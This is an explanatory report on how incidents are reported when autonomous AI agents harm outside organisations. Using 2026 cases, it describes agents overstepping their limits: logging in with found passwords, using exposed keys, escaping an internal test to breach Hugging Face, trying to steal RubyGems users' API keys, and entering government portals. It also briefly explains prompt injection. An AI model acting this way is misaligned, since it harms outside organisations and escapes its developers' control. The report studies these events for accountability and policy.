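# Incident reporting when autonomous AI agents harm outside organisations

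## What counts as an AI agent harming an outside organisation, and who needs to be told?

Incident reporting means telling others about events that caused harm, or nearly did, so that they can respond and learn from them. Aviation, health care and heavy industry have formal reporting systems, and investigators use the reports to trace accidents back to their causes (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). Incident reporting for AI is still at an early stage and is poorly suited to AI agents.

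An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction at each step. A person reads a chatbot's answer and decides what to do with it, but an agent built on the same model may search, log in, download files, and write and run a program before anyone looks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from single tasks to goals that take many steps, so an incident has to be reconstructed from a whole sequence of actions. The paper cites recent cases in which agents from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

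Suppose a research firm asks an agent to collect regional employment statistics. The agent finds that a labour agency keeps the newest figures behind a login page, so it logs in with a password it found in an old public document and downloads the tables. The company that built the agent's underlying model is the developer. The research firm, which put the agent to use, is the deployer. The labour agency is the affected organisation, meaning an outside body harmed by an agent that it neither ran nor agreed to deal with.

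The developer and deployer can be the same company, because AI companies run agents themselves in training, testing and internal work. In those cases, no customer is watching the agent. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the similar terms "provider" and "deployer", which appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The terms match only loosely, because a provider under the Act puts its system or model on the market or into service, whereas a developer can cause harm with a model it is still testing.

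An incident is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm or unauthorised access. The labour agency case is an incident even if the agent only read a few tables. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, for example if the agent's login had failed because the labour agency had changed its password the day before.

Agents also harm the people who use them. Ezell and colleagues mention one that had remote access to its user's computer and altered the system until it was unusable. That user knew straight away what had happened and whom to ask about it, but the labour agency may not know either of these things.

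### Notification, report and public disclosure

A notification tells the affected organisation what happened so that it can stop the damage. Once the labour agency hears that an agent has used one of its passwords, it can change the password, work out what data was taken and warn anyone whose data was in the tables. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did this after an incident with one of its own agents. According to *For the General Counsel*, a note to corporate lawyers from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the institute worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agent had left there, suspend the account and notify affected users. The firm adds that other organisations may have no comparable process.

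A report goes to a public authority or an official reporting body, so that the authority can learn and act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers the Act's reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, gives the first aim as early warning, so that authorities can spot harmful patterns while they are still small. Its other aims are corrective measures, clear accountability for providers and public trust. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, stress learning across borders, so that other countries can avoid repeating a failure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also mentions using reports to check whether safety measures work and to estimate risks for insurance policies.

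Public disclosure is the main route to accountability, since customers, journalists, legislators and courts can only respond to what they know about. It also carries a risk that the other two mostly avoid, because a detailed account of an unfixed weakness is useful to attackers.

None of these can replace the others. If the developer only files a confidential report with a regulator, the labour agency's password still works and is still in circulation. If the developer only telephones the agency, the regulator won't learn that the same thing happened at six other agencies. A blog post four months later about "a government website" is too late to help the agency and too vague to help the regulator.

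### Who knows and who is harmed

In an ordinary data breach, the organisation that was attacked has both the evidence and the duty to report. If a thief breaks into a retailer's customer database, the traces are on the retailer's own machines, and breach-notification laws require the retailer to tell a regulator, the people concerned, or both, though it may be slow or reluctant to do so. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that conventional security reporting is based on this arrangement, in which a malicious outsider exploits a weakness in a system and the system's operator is harmed.

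When an agent causes an incident, the evidence is divided between the organisation it harmed and the companies that developed or deployed it. The labour agency's server records a successful login from an unfamiliar address. Because the password was correct, the visit looks much like an employee working from home, and quite possibly nobody ever examines it. The record doesn't identify the model, the task or the company behind it. According to Ezell and colleagues, finding the cause requires the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, details of the tools it used, and its chain of thought, which is the written reasoning an agent produces as it works. Developers and deployers hold all of this material. Public incident databases usually lack it because contributions are voluntary and the material can be sensitive.

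Even a well-equipped victim may be unable to find out alone which AI model harmed it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an AI agent that the company, a platform for sharing AI models, detected in July 2026. Hugging Face fed more than 17,000 recorded events into its own analysis tools and reconstructed the timeline within hours. It could tell which credentials the intruder had touched but not which model was responsible or whose it was, and most organisations would find out far less.

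However, a developer may hold the logs of an incident without having read them, and so may not know it happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single actor can see all the signs of harm. It cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents in general, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often a developer would miss an agent entering another organisation's network. Still, it suggests that a fair number of developers will first hear of an incident from an outsider, if the outsider can work out whom to contact.

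Existing rules do little to bring the two halves of the evidence together. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every reporting duty in its sample falls on a single party and covers only what that party runs. Providers report on their models, deployers on how they use them, and public bodies on themselves. No institution in any of the twenty jurisdictions is responsible for combining these reports. In the invented case, the developer would report on its model and the labour agency on its server, and the two accounts might never be combined.

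### Three definitions of an AI incident

The bodies that collect or regulate AI incidents do not agree on what one is, and near misses divide them most.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if harm occurs. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not is an "AI hazard", a category that explicitly includes near misses. Harm during development counts, even before any wide release, and financial or reputational harm to an organisation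 counts as harm to property. An agent that costs an outside organisation money during a developer's test has therefore caused an incident under the OECD definition.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of documented cases, includes some near misses. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. An event counts as a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. For example, it is a near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

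The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which must lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This excludes near misses and many actual harms. The European Commission notes in its draft that the Act does not define a plain "incident" or require anyone to report one. The Commission also interprets "irreversible" narrowly in the draft, giving examples such as records that nobody can reliably restore and infrastructure that needs physical rebuilding.

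Applied to the labour agency, the three definitions come apart quickly.

| What happens | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets in, and the agency spends heavily on closing and checking its site | Incident | Incident | Only if the harm to property is "serious" |
| The agent gets in and reads some tables, with no further effect | Probably a hazard | Doubtful without an adverse consequence | Almost certainly not |
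| An agency employee happens to cut the agent off at the login page | Hazard | Incident, as a near harm | No |
| The developer's own filter stops the agent at the login page | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Usually not | No |

The second row is awkward for all three because none of them plainly treats unauthorised access as a harm in itself, whereas computer-security law does. NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, defines an incident as an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, so a stranger reading restricted files counts as an incident. This definition is better for agents. The labour agency needs to know that its login failed to keep a visitor out, whether or not the visitor broke anything, and on the day of discovery nobody can say for certain what the visitor took.

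The cases in the last row, where a safeguard worked, matter for learning. A developer whose filter stops forty attempts on other people's logins in a month has learned something important about its agents that nobody else knows. A public archive of harms can reasonably leave such cases out because no one was harmed, but other high-risk fields track near misses as part of how they detect trouble. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

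They also ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If an agent tries the same trick on thirty agencies, a regulator could log one event or thirty. Atherton and McGregor allow both, with one record for the whole episode and separate records for the parts worth finding individually. The choice affects any attempt to measure the reporting rate, which is the share of incidents that people report. The number of reports alone can't show whether that rate has changed, because it can rise when agents cause more harm or when companies report a larger share of it.

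Public incident collections can't show what share of incidents gets reported. The AI Incident Database relies on publicly documented events. The OECD's monitor finds its cases through a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, and the OECD acknowledges in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that these are probably only a subset of all incidents. If a developer kept quiet about an event and the affected organisation didn't notice it, neither collection would include it, however broadly "incident" was defined.

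### Agents and criminals

Criminal use of AI agents is a separate problem. Atherton and McGregor distinguish misuse, where a person intentionally uses AI to do harm, from failure, where a system does something harmful contrary to its intended task. The statistics-gathering agent is a failure because nobody told it to do harm. The distinction matters for reporting because a law can require an identifiable company to report a failure, but criminals will not report their own misuse.

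Hijacked agents fall between accidents and deliberate misuse, because an attacker intends the harm but the deployer does not. In a technique known as prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads it may follow them. Pustozerova and colleagues treat these cases as security incidents, for which investigators need more information about the attacker.

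An organisation that has been harmed may not be able to tell these cases apart. In its notice of 16 July 2026, Hugging Face wrote of an "attacker" and supposed that the agents ran either on a commercial model whose safety rules had been bypassed or on an unrestricted model that anyone could download. It also reported the incident to law enforcement. Both guesses were wrong. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped from an internal test, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the police.

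## How did the incidents of 2026 come to light?

The public learned of 2026's AI agent incidents out of order. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) called the first known cyber incident carried out by unreleased AI systems. OpenAI's part in two earlier incidents became public only in September. In May, agents that outside researchers attribute to OpenAI had flooded a software registry, and in June an unreleased OpenAI model had entered an Australian government health portal.

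### Hugging Face

Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, and OpenAI's admission followed on 21 July. OpenAI identified two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and said they had been taking part in an internal test of hacking ability.

Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, write that OpenAI waited five days to confirm the incident. That is the time between two public statements, and it doesn't show how long OpenAI had known. In July, Arnold and Llerena still listed as open questions how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long that took and how quickly it alerted those affected. Five days was fairly quick if OpenAI's staff first recognised their own agents from Hugging Face's notice, but slow if they already knew when Hugging Face went to the police about an unknown attacker.

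OpenAI later published a technical report and let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). OpenAI also reported the break-in to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most powerful AI models. The AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

In July, Arnold and Llerena also asked whether OpenAI had seen any similar incidents beforehand that should have warned it. Similar incidents had happened, but OpenAI says it discovered the Australian ones only in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and testing because of the Hugging Face incident.

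### RubyGems and the disused wikis

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share packages of Ruby code. On 11 May hundreds of malicious packages appeared there, and The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) puts the total for the month at more than 2,000. On 12 May Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team publicly announced "a major malicious attack" and a pause on new sign-ups, but did not name a culprit.

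On 11 September, 123 days after the event, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the uploads to agents that OpenAI was running internally. The three outside researchers worked from the packages, which anyone could download, and spoke to RubyGems and to RubyDoc.info, a documentation site that the agents had also abused. They had no access to the agents' chain of thought or to any other record of what the agents had been doing.

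Kitts and colleagues have circumstantial but fairly strong evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. The programmer Simon Willison went through it the next day in a blog post with the same title as their report, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026). Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. The agents were also collecting the same kind of files, in similar ways, as another group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own. Willison finds this overlap the most convincing point, and it is certainly better evidence than the "oai" labels, which anyone could have typed. Kitts and colleagues write that they "believe" the agents were OpenAI's, but Muncaster (2026) writes in the trade press article *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* that researchers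 "confirm" it.

The other group of agents had been using disused wikis, websites that any visitor can edit, while carrying out research tasks. Three of the four people who exposed that case later wrote the RubyGems report. The account of the wikis was public by 4 September, when Willison linked to it, but the date of the events is unknown. Victims are especially unlikely to raise the alarm when a wiki is disused, because hardly anyone is looking after it.

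According to Kitts and colleagues, OpenAI had not told RubyGems of its role in the attack before their report came out. Willison sees two possible explanations and dislikes both. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it had found the attack and decided not to contact RubyGems. The Medicare case suggests a milder version of the second explanation, in which OpenAI had found the attack but was waiting to finish its investigation before disclosing it.

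Whatever the reason, the silence may have delayed a security fix. The agents had tried to steal users' API keys, the credentials that programs use to log in, through a weakness that nobody at RubyGems knew about. Kitts and colleagues don't know whether the attempt worked. RubyGems fixed the weakness more than two months later, after it came to light independently. A developer that had read its agents' logs in May could have told RubyGems about it straight away.

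### The Medicare statistics portal

The best-documented delay concerns a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. In June the company was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. The model had trouble finding them and got into non-public parts of the website, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia. There it retrieved internal files and wrote others to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

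OpenAI first told Services Australia 83 days after the breach. Some accounts say 84 days, including Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a summary of press reports. That figure comes from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement of the breach, in which he dated the access to 18 June and the notice to 10 September (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026, transcript on his website).

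The breach and OpenAI's email were 83 days apart by both Australian and American dates. The count of 84 comes from using the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives both events in Australian Eastern Standard Time, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November at a senator's request. The agent got in at around four or five in the morning on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, when it was still 9 September there.

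OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for all or nearly all of the first 54 days after it happened. Its security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, which fits the company's statement that it found the Australian cases in mid-August. OpenAI then waited 29 more days before telling the Australian government. The government took another 14 days to tell the public, on 24 September, 97 days after the breach.

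So a little over half of the total delay came from failing to detect the breach, and more willingness to report could not have shortened it. During the 29 days, OpenAI had something to report but chose to wait. It said it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. The government's own two-week delay had a similar cause. When a journalist questioned the timing of the announcement, Albanese answered that it "was about ascertaining the facts". The tabled messages also show that staff in Canberra worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

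The form of the notice caused further delay. OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email about a "security vulnerability" to a public inbox where Services Australia collects tip-offs about weaknesses in its systems. Staff checked the inbox once a day and got to the email on the afternoon of 11 September, about 35 hours after it arrived. They treated it as a tip-off, so they first tested whether the weakness was real. On 15 September they confirmed that it was, and Services Australia told the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact it for details until 22 September, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny.

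OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad. Albanese complained to Altman about the delay and the public mailbox.

OpenAI's first notice was inaccurate, even after four weeks of investigation. Its security team wrote in the email that its review had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but in the statement published at the end of September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. This may have been the most urgent fact for the people running the portal, since they could have changed any exposed passwords or keys the same day. An early, incomplete notice would have served them better, provided that OpenAI marked what was missing and supplied it later.

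OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September. "We should have shared preliminary findings sooner", the company wrote in the post, as quoted by Smalley and Greig. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then travelled to Australia and conceded to lawmakers on 6 October that the company had botched its response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

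### A faster notice in New South Wales

The Medicare portal was one of four Australian government sites that OpenAI listed in its statement. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool and received configuration details and operational logs along with the statistics. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key they had found to query a reporting system. OpenAI was unsure how much of that system the department had meant to make public. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency, agents collected material that appears to have already been public, and tried but failed to get past access controls.

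Another case surfaced days after the apology. In June, OpenAI's agents had entered a New South Wales government website and accessed historical, non-public data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which again relays the Guardian's reporting. After a 48-hour review, the company told the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate. It told the public on 2 October, the day ABC News published *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

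The time between finding the access and telling the affected government therefore fell from at least 29 days to about two. The bushfire case may have been simpler to investigate, and OpenAI was by then under heavy public pressure, but the contrast still makes it hard to believe that the first notice to Services Australia had to take a month. Detection was as slow as before. OpenAI took between 91 and 120 days to find the bushfire access, depending on which day in June it occurred, and the Guardian attributed the delay to the volume of records under review.

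### Google and Anthropic

Much less is public about the cases that involved other developers. Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside lab. Google took nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked it for comment. Google was the developer and the lab was probably the deployer, so either could have disclosed the hacks. It is unknown whether either told the companies privately in the meantime. If one did, the public silence did less harm, because the companies could have secured their systems.

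Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. By the end of September it had not named them, according to Smalley and Greig. It later published a report that Fischer and Presta call comprehensive. Anthropic did better than Google because it disclosed the incidents before a newspaper forced it to. But without the names, a customer of one of those organisations can't tell from the disclosure that it was affected, and a journalist can't ask the organisation whether Anthropic's account is right. A company can have good reasons to withhold a name, especially if the victim asks it to or the weakness hasn't been fixed.

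### The dates side by side

The numbers in brackets count days from the event. Australian cases follow Australian dates.

| Case and developer | Happened | Developer found it | Affected organisation heard from developer | Authority learned | Public learned | Who spoke first in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems (attributed to OpenAI) | 11 May | Unknown | Not before 11 September (123) | Unknown | Of the attack, 12 May (1); of OpenAI's role, 11 September (123) | RubyGems on the attack, outside researchers on OpenAI |
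| Disused wikis (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August (54) | 10 September (83) | 15 September (88), from Services Australia | 24 September (97) | Australian government |
| New South Wales bushfire data (OpenAI) | June, day unknown | 29 September (91 to 120) | About 1 October (93 to 122) | About 1 October (93 to 122) | 2 October (94 to 123) | OpenAI |
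| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July, day unknown | Unknown | By 21 July | Police by 16 July, from Hugging Face; EU AI Office, date unknown | Of the attack, 16 July; of OpenAI's role, 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Three companies (Google) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | After nearly two months | Google, after a newspaper asked |
| At least three organisations (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | July | Anthropic |

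The table has the most blanks where the developer was the only source. The Medicare row is nearly complete because the affected organisation was a government agency, and a senator could ask for its correspondence. RubyGems and Hugging Face published their own accounts. For the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure, there is no second source for the missing dates, so nobody outside can calculate how long they waited.

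### OpenAI's search of its own records

Most of what is known about OpenAI's earlier incidents comes from the review it began after the Hugging Face incident. The company is going back through billions of past training and evaluation runs to identify other organisations that its agents affected. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) puts the material at roughly 50 petabytes. OpenAI says the review costs it more than US$500,000 a day. A smaller developer would struggle to pay for a search on that scale, so its past incidents might never be discovered.

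By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. The notifications concerned "misaligned agent activity", the company's phrase as quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The phrase covers a wide range of behaviour, so the total is not a count of break-ins. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* notes that four Australian government bodies are among the recipients. If those are the four in OpenAI's statement, at least one notification went to an institute whose systems the agents never compromised. One organisation may also have suffered several incidents.

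In another way, the figure is too low, because it stops three days before OpenAI found the bushfire case. On 25 September, two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that OpenAI was still trying to establish the full scope of what its agents had done (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). That day OpenAI also disclosed that agents had leaked 53 images belonging to users of its chatbot, ChatGPT. It declined to say whether the images identified real people or when the agents had posted them, so the delay cannot be measured.

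Some cases from the summer involved failed or borderline behaviour. Smalley and Greig mention that OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website. They also mention that the agents copied publicly accessible data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, without their trainers' authorisation. The failed breach was a near miss, and victims are unlikely to report near misses because they suffer no harm.

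OpenAI says it will detect incidents faster in future. It says its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. It has also blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, so models there see stored copies of web pages. If OpenAI is right about its monitoring, the 54-day wait in the Medicare case came from a system that it was able to improve within months. Outsiders can't easily test the claim, because it concerns what a new system would have done with old events.

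### Who found which cases

RubyGems and Hugging Face each noticed the agents on their own. The agents were hard to miss, since RubyGems had a flood of junk packages to clear and Hugging Face had a long trail of recorded events to analyse. Neither could tell whose agents they were. Hugging Face found out five days after publicly disclosing the incident, while RubyGems learned from researchers 122 days after its first alert.

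Services Australia seems to have noticed nothing before it opened OpenAI's email, and its staff then spent four days confirming that the weakness existed. The agent had briefly visited a public-facing website in the early morning and left few traces, so the breach would probably still be unknown without OpenAI's search. OpenAI found the bushfire case in the same search. Victims appear to find the noisy incidents and miss the quiet ones, although a handful of cases can only suggest this. The quiet ones are not necessarily less serious, because an agency can't replace stolen credentials if it doesn't know they are gone, whereas people can see and remove a flood of packages.

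OpenAI's search for other affected organisations also depended on a victim. The search, which led to more than 100 notifications, began after Hugging Face detected a break-in to its systems and made it public. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder or dealt with it privately, OpenAI might have started its search much later.

Journalists and legislators mostly brought out details of cases that someone else had already found. The *Wall Street Journal* had evidently heard about the Gemini case before Google said anything publicly, so the newspaper's question determined when the public learned of a case that others already knew about. The exact Medicare timeline came out through the Australian parliament in late November, two months after the announcement. Until then, the public knew only that OpenAI had dated the discovery to "mid-August".

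### Research or security

The parties described the incidents in different terms, and they also differed in whom they told and when. RubyGems described a malicious attack and warned the public within a day. Hugging Face described a security incident and informed both the police and the public. OpenAI described the Australian cases as things its models had done in training and evaluation, and planned to write to the agencies after completing its investigation. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's wording caused its delay. Victims also have simpler reasons to speak quickly, because their users need protection and someone else is at fault.

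The effect is easier to trace in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team sent the notice, but wrote it much like an outside researcher's report asking the owner to fix a flaw. Such reports are common, and organisations keep public inboxes for them, but here OpenAI's own model had already used the flaw to get in. An agency that receives a report of a flaw checks whether the flaw exists, and Services Australia did this from 11 to 15 September. If OpenAI had reported the same facts as a breach, to the people who respond to breaches, the agency could have started by asking what the intruder had taken. The email did mention that the model had read internal files, so Services Australia could also have recognised the breach sooner.

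What a developer counts as a security matter also affects which cases it discloses. OpenAI decided that the events at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare did not meet its criterion for disclosure because they "seemed consistent with public access". This is reasonable if one considers only what the agents obtained, but agents had also tried to get past the institute's access controls. According to Information Age, the agent that breached the Medicare portal on 19 June had first tried to reach non-public medical data at the institute, and moved on to Services Australia when that failed.

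## Why might a company stay silent?

A developer that finds an incident in its own logs often has a choice about whether to tell anyone, because the affected organisation may have noticed nothing. Anthropic had this choice in July because two of the three organisations whose systems its agents entered had not detected the activity, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Anthropic disclosed the incidents, but a company that considered only the likely harm to itself could easily have stayed silent. OpenAI had less choice about Hugging Face. It says it learned of that attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November.

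### What telling can cost

An affected organisation may sue for its losses. It has no contract with the developer, so it would usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, reports the views of more than 20 members of the country's legal community. Most thought existing law could handle many cases involving agents. They also expected claimants to have great difficulty proving fault, because several companies are involved in any one agent and because cost or trade secrecy can prevent claimants from getting all the facts.

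Those difficulties protect a developer that says nothing. In the hypothetical labour agency case, the agency can't sue until it knows whose agent logged in, and it can't show carelessness without records that the developer holds. A detailed disclosure would give it both. The Singapore group also considered strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove fault. This would help the agency in court but give the developer even more reason to keep quiet, since admitting the event would establish most of what the victim has to prove.

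Regulators who hear of one incident can demand records of others. Customers may leave, particularly those who were about to give the same agents access to their own systems, and investors may decide the company is worth less.

A disclosure helps rivals even if no customers switch to them. A useful account of an incident shows competitors how the developer tests its models, what an unreleased model can do and which defences failed. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review in which Anthropic found its three cases. The public benefited from that review, but the disclosure had hurt OpenAI's reputation.

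### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The risk of criminal charges is harder to judge. The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. If OpenAI's employees had broken into Hugging Face by hand, the law would almost certainly apply. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September that the published accounts would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

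But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A court would have to decide whether the company itself had accessed the computers, and whether it had done so intentionally.

On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, a company whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users. The court found that the user had probably accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Perplexity's servers communicated only with the user's computer, which then communicated with Amazon. The law firm Shumaker quotes the court as calling the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

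The ruling gives some reassurance to a developer whose customer gave the agent its task, but much less to one running its own tests, which has no customer to treat as the person who gained access. So if any legal person accessed Hugging Face's computers, OpenAI is the obvious candidate. The judges also said, in effect, that they could reach a different result if an agent had more autonomy or communicated more directly with the other side's servers.

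Intent is the bigger obstacle for a prosecutor. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says its staff did not know about the attack while it was happening. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under current law. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that Kiran Raj, another former senior official, thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company. Anthropic's cases are even harder to prosecute, because some prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation, as the technology blog Techdirt points out.

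Cohen and colleagues suggest recklessness as a way round this problem. One part of the CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company might be reckless if it set a powerful model to exploit software weaknesses, switched off the safeguards and left some connection to the internet. However, recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

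They also cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The comparison is imperfect because Morris released a program he had designed to spread to other people's computers, whereas OpenAI believed it was running a contained test.

Each incident does strengthen the case that developers knew their agents could cause harm. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could claim it didn't know they might. If courts accept that argument, each disclosure increases the legal risk for every developer whose agents misbehave afterwards. It would also weaken another possible defence. According to an essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, the unpredictability of AI models may shield developers from liability for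 crimes that require knowledge or intent. A developer that wants to use that defence has a reason not to study its agents' misbehaviour too closely.

Federal prosecutors had shown little interest in bringing such a case by late September. The FBI had announced no investigation, and its director, Kash Patel, suggested that it would pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. In an executive order on 2 June, President Trump had told the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers. It is unclear whether that wording covers a company whose agent breaks into a computer when nobody asked it to.

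*AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. According to a summary in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Prosecutors would have far less to prove about intent under the bill. Its prospects are doubtful because Hawley's call for new AI regulation, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

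For now, a developer's lawyers can advise that a conviction is unlikely, but they can't rule one out. They also know that if the company published an account of the incident, it would be among the best evidence against the company.

### What followed disclosure in 2026

Official demands began within two weeks of OpenAI's admission on 21 July, as Dempsey recounts in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August, asking it to preserve its records and warning that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 20 August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and served a subpoena on 30 September. By then the inquiry had grown from the Hugging Face break-in to multiple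 "incidents".

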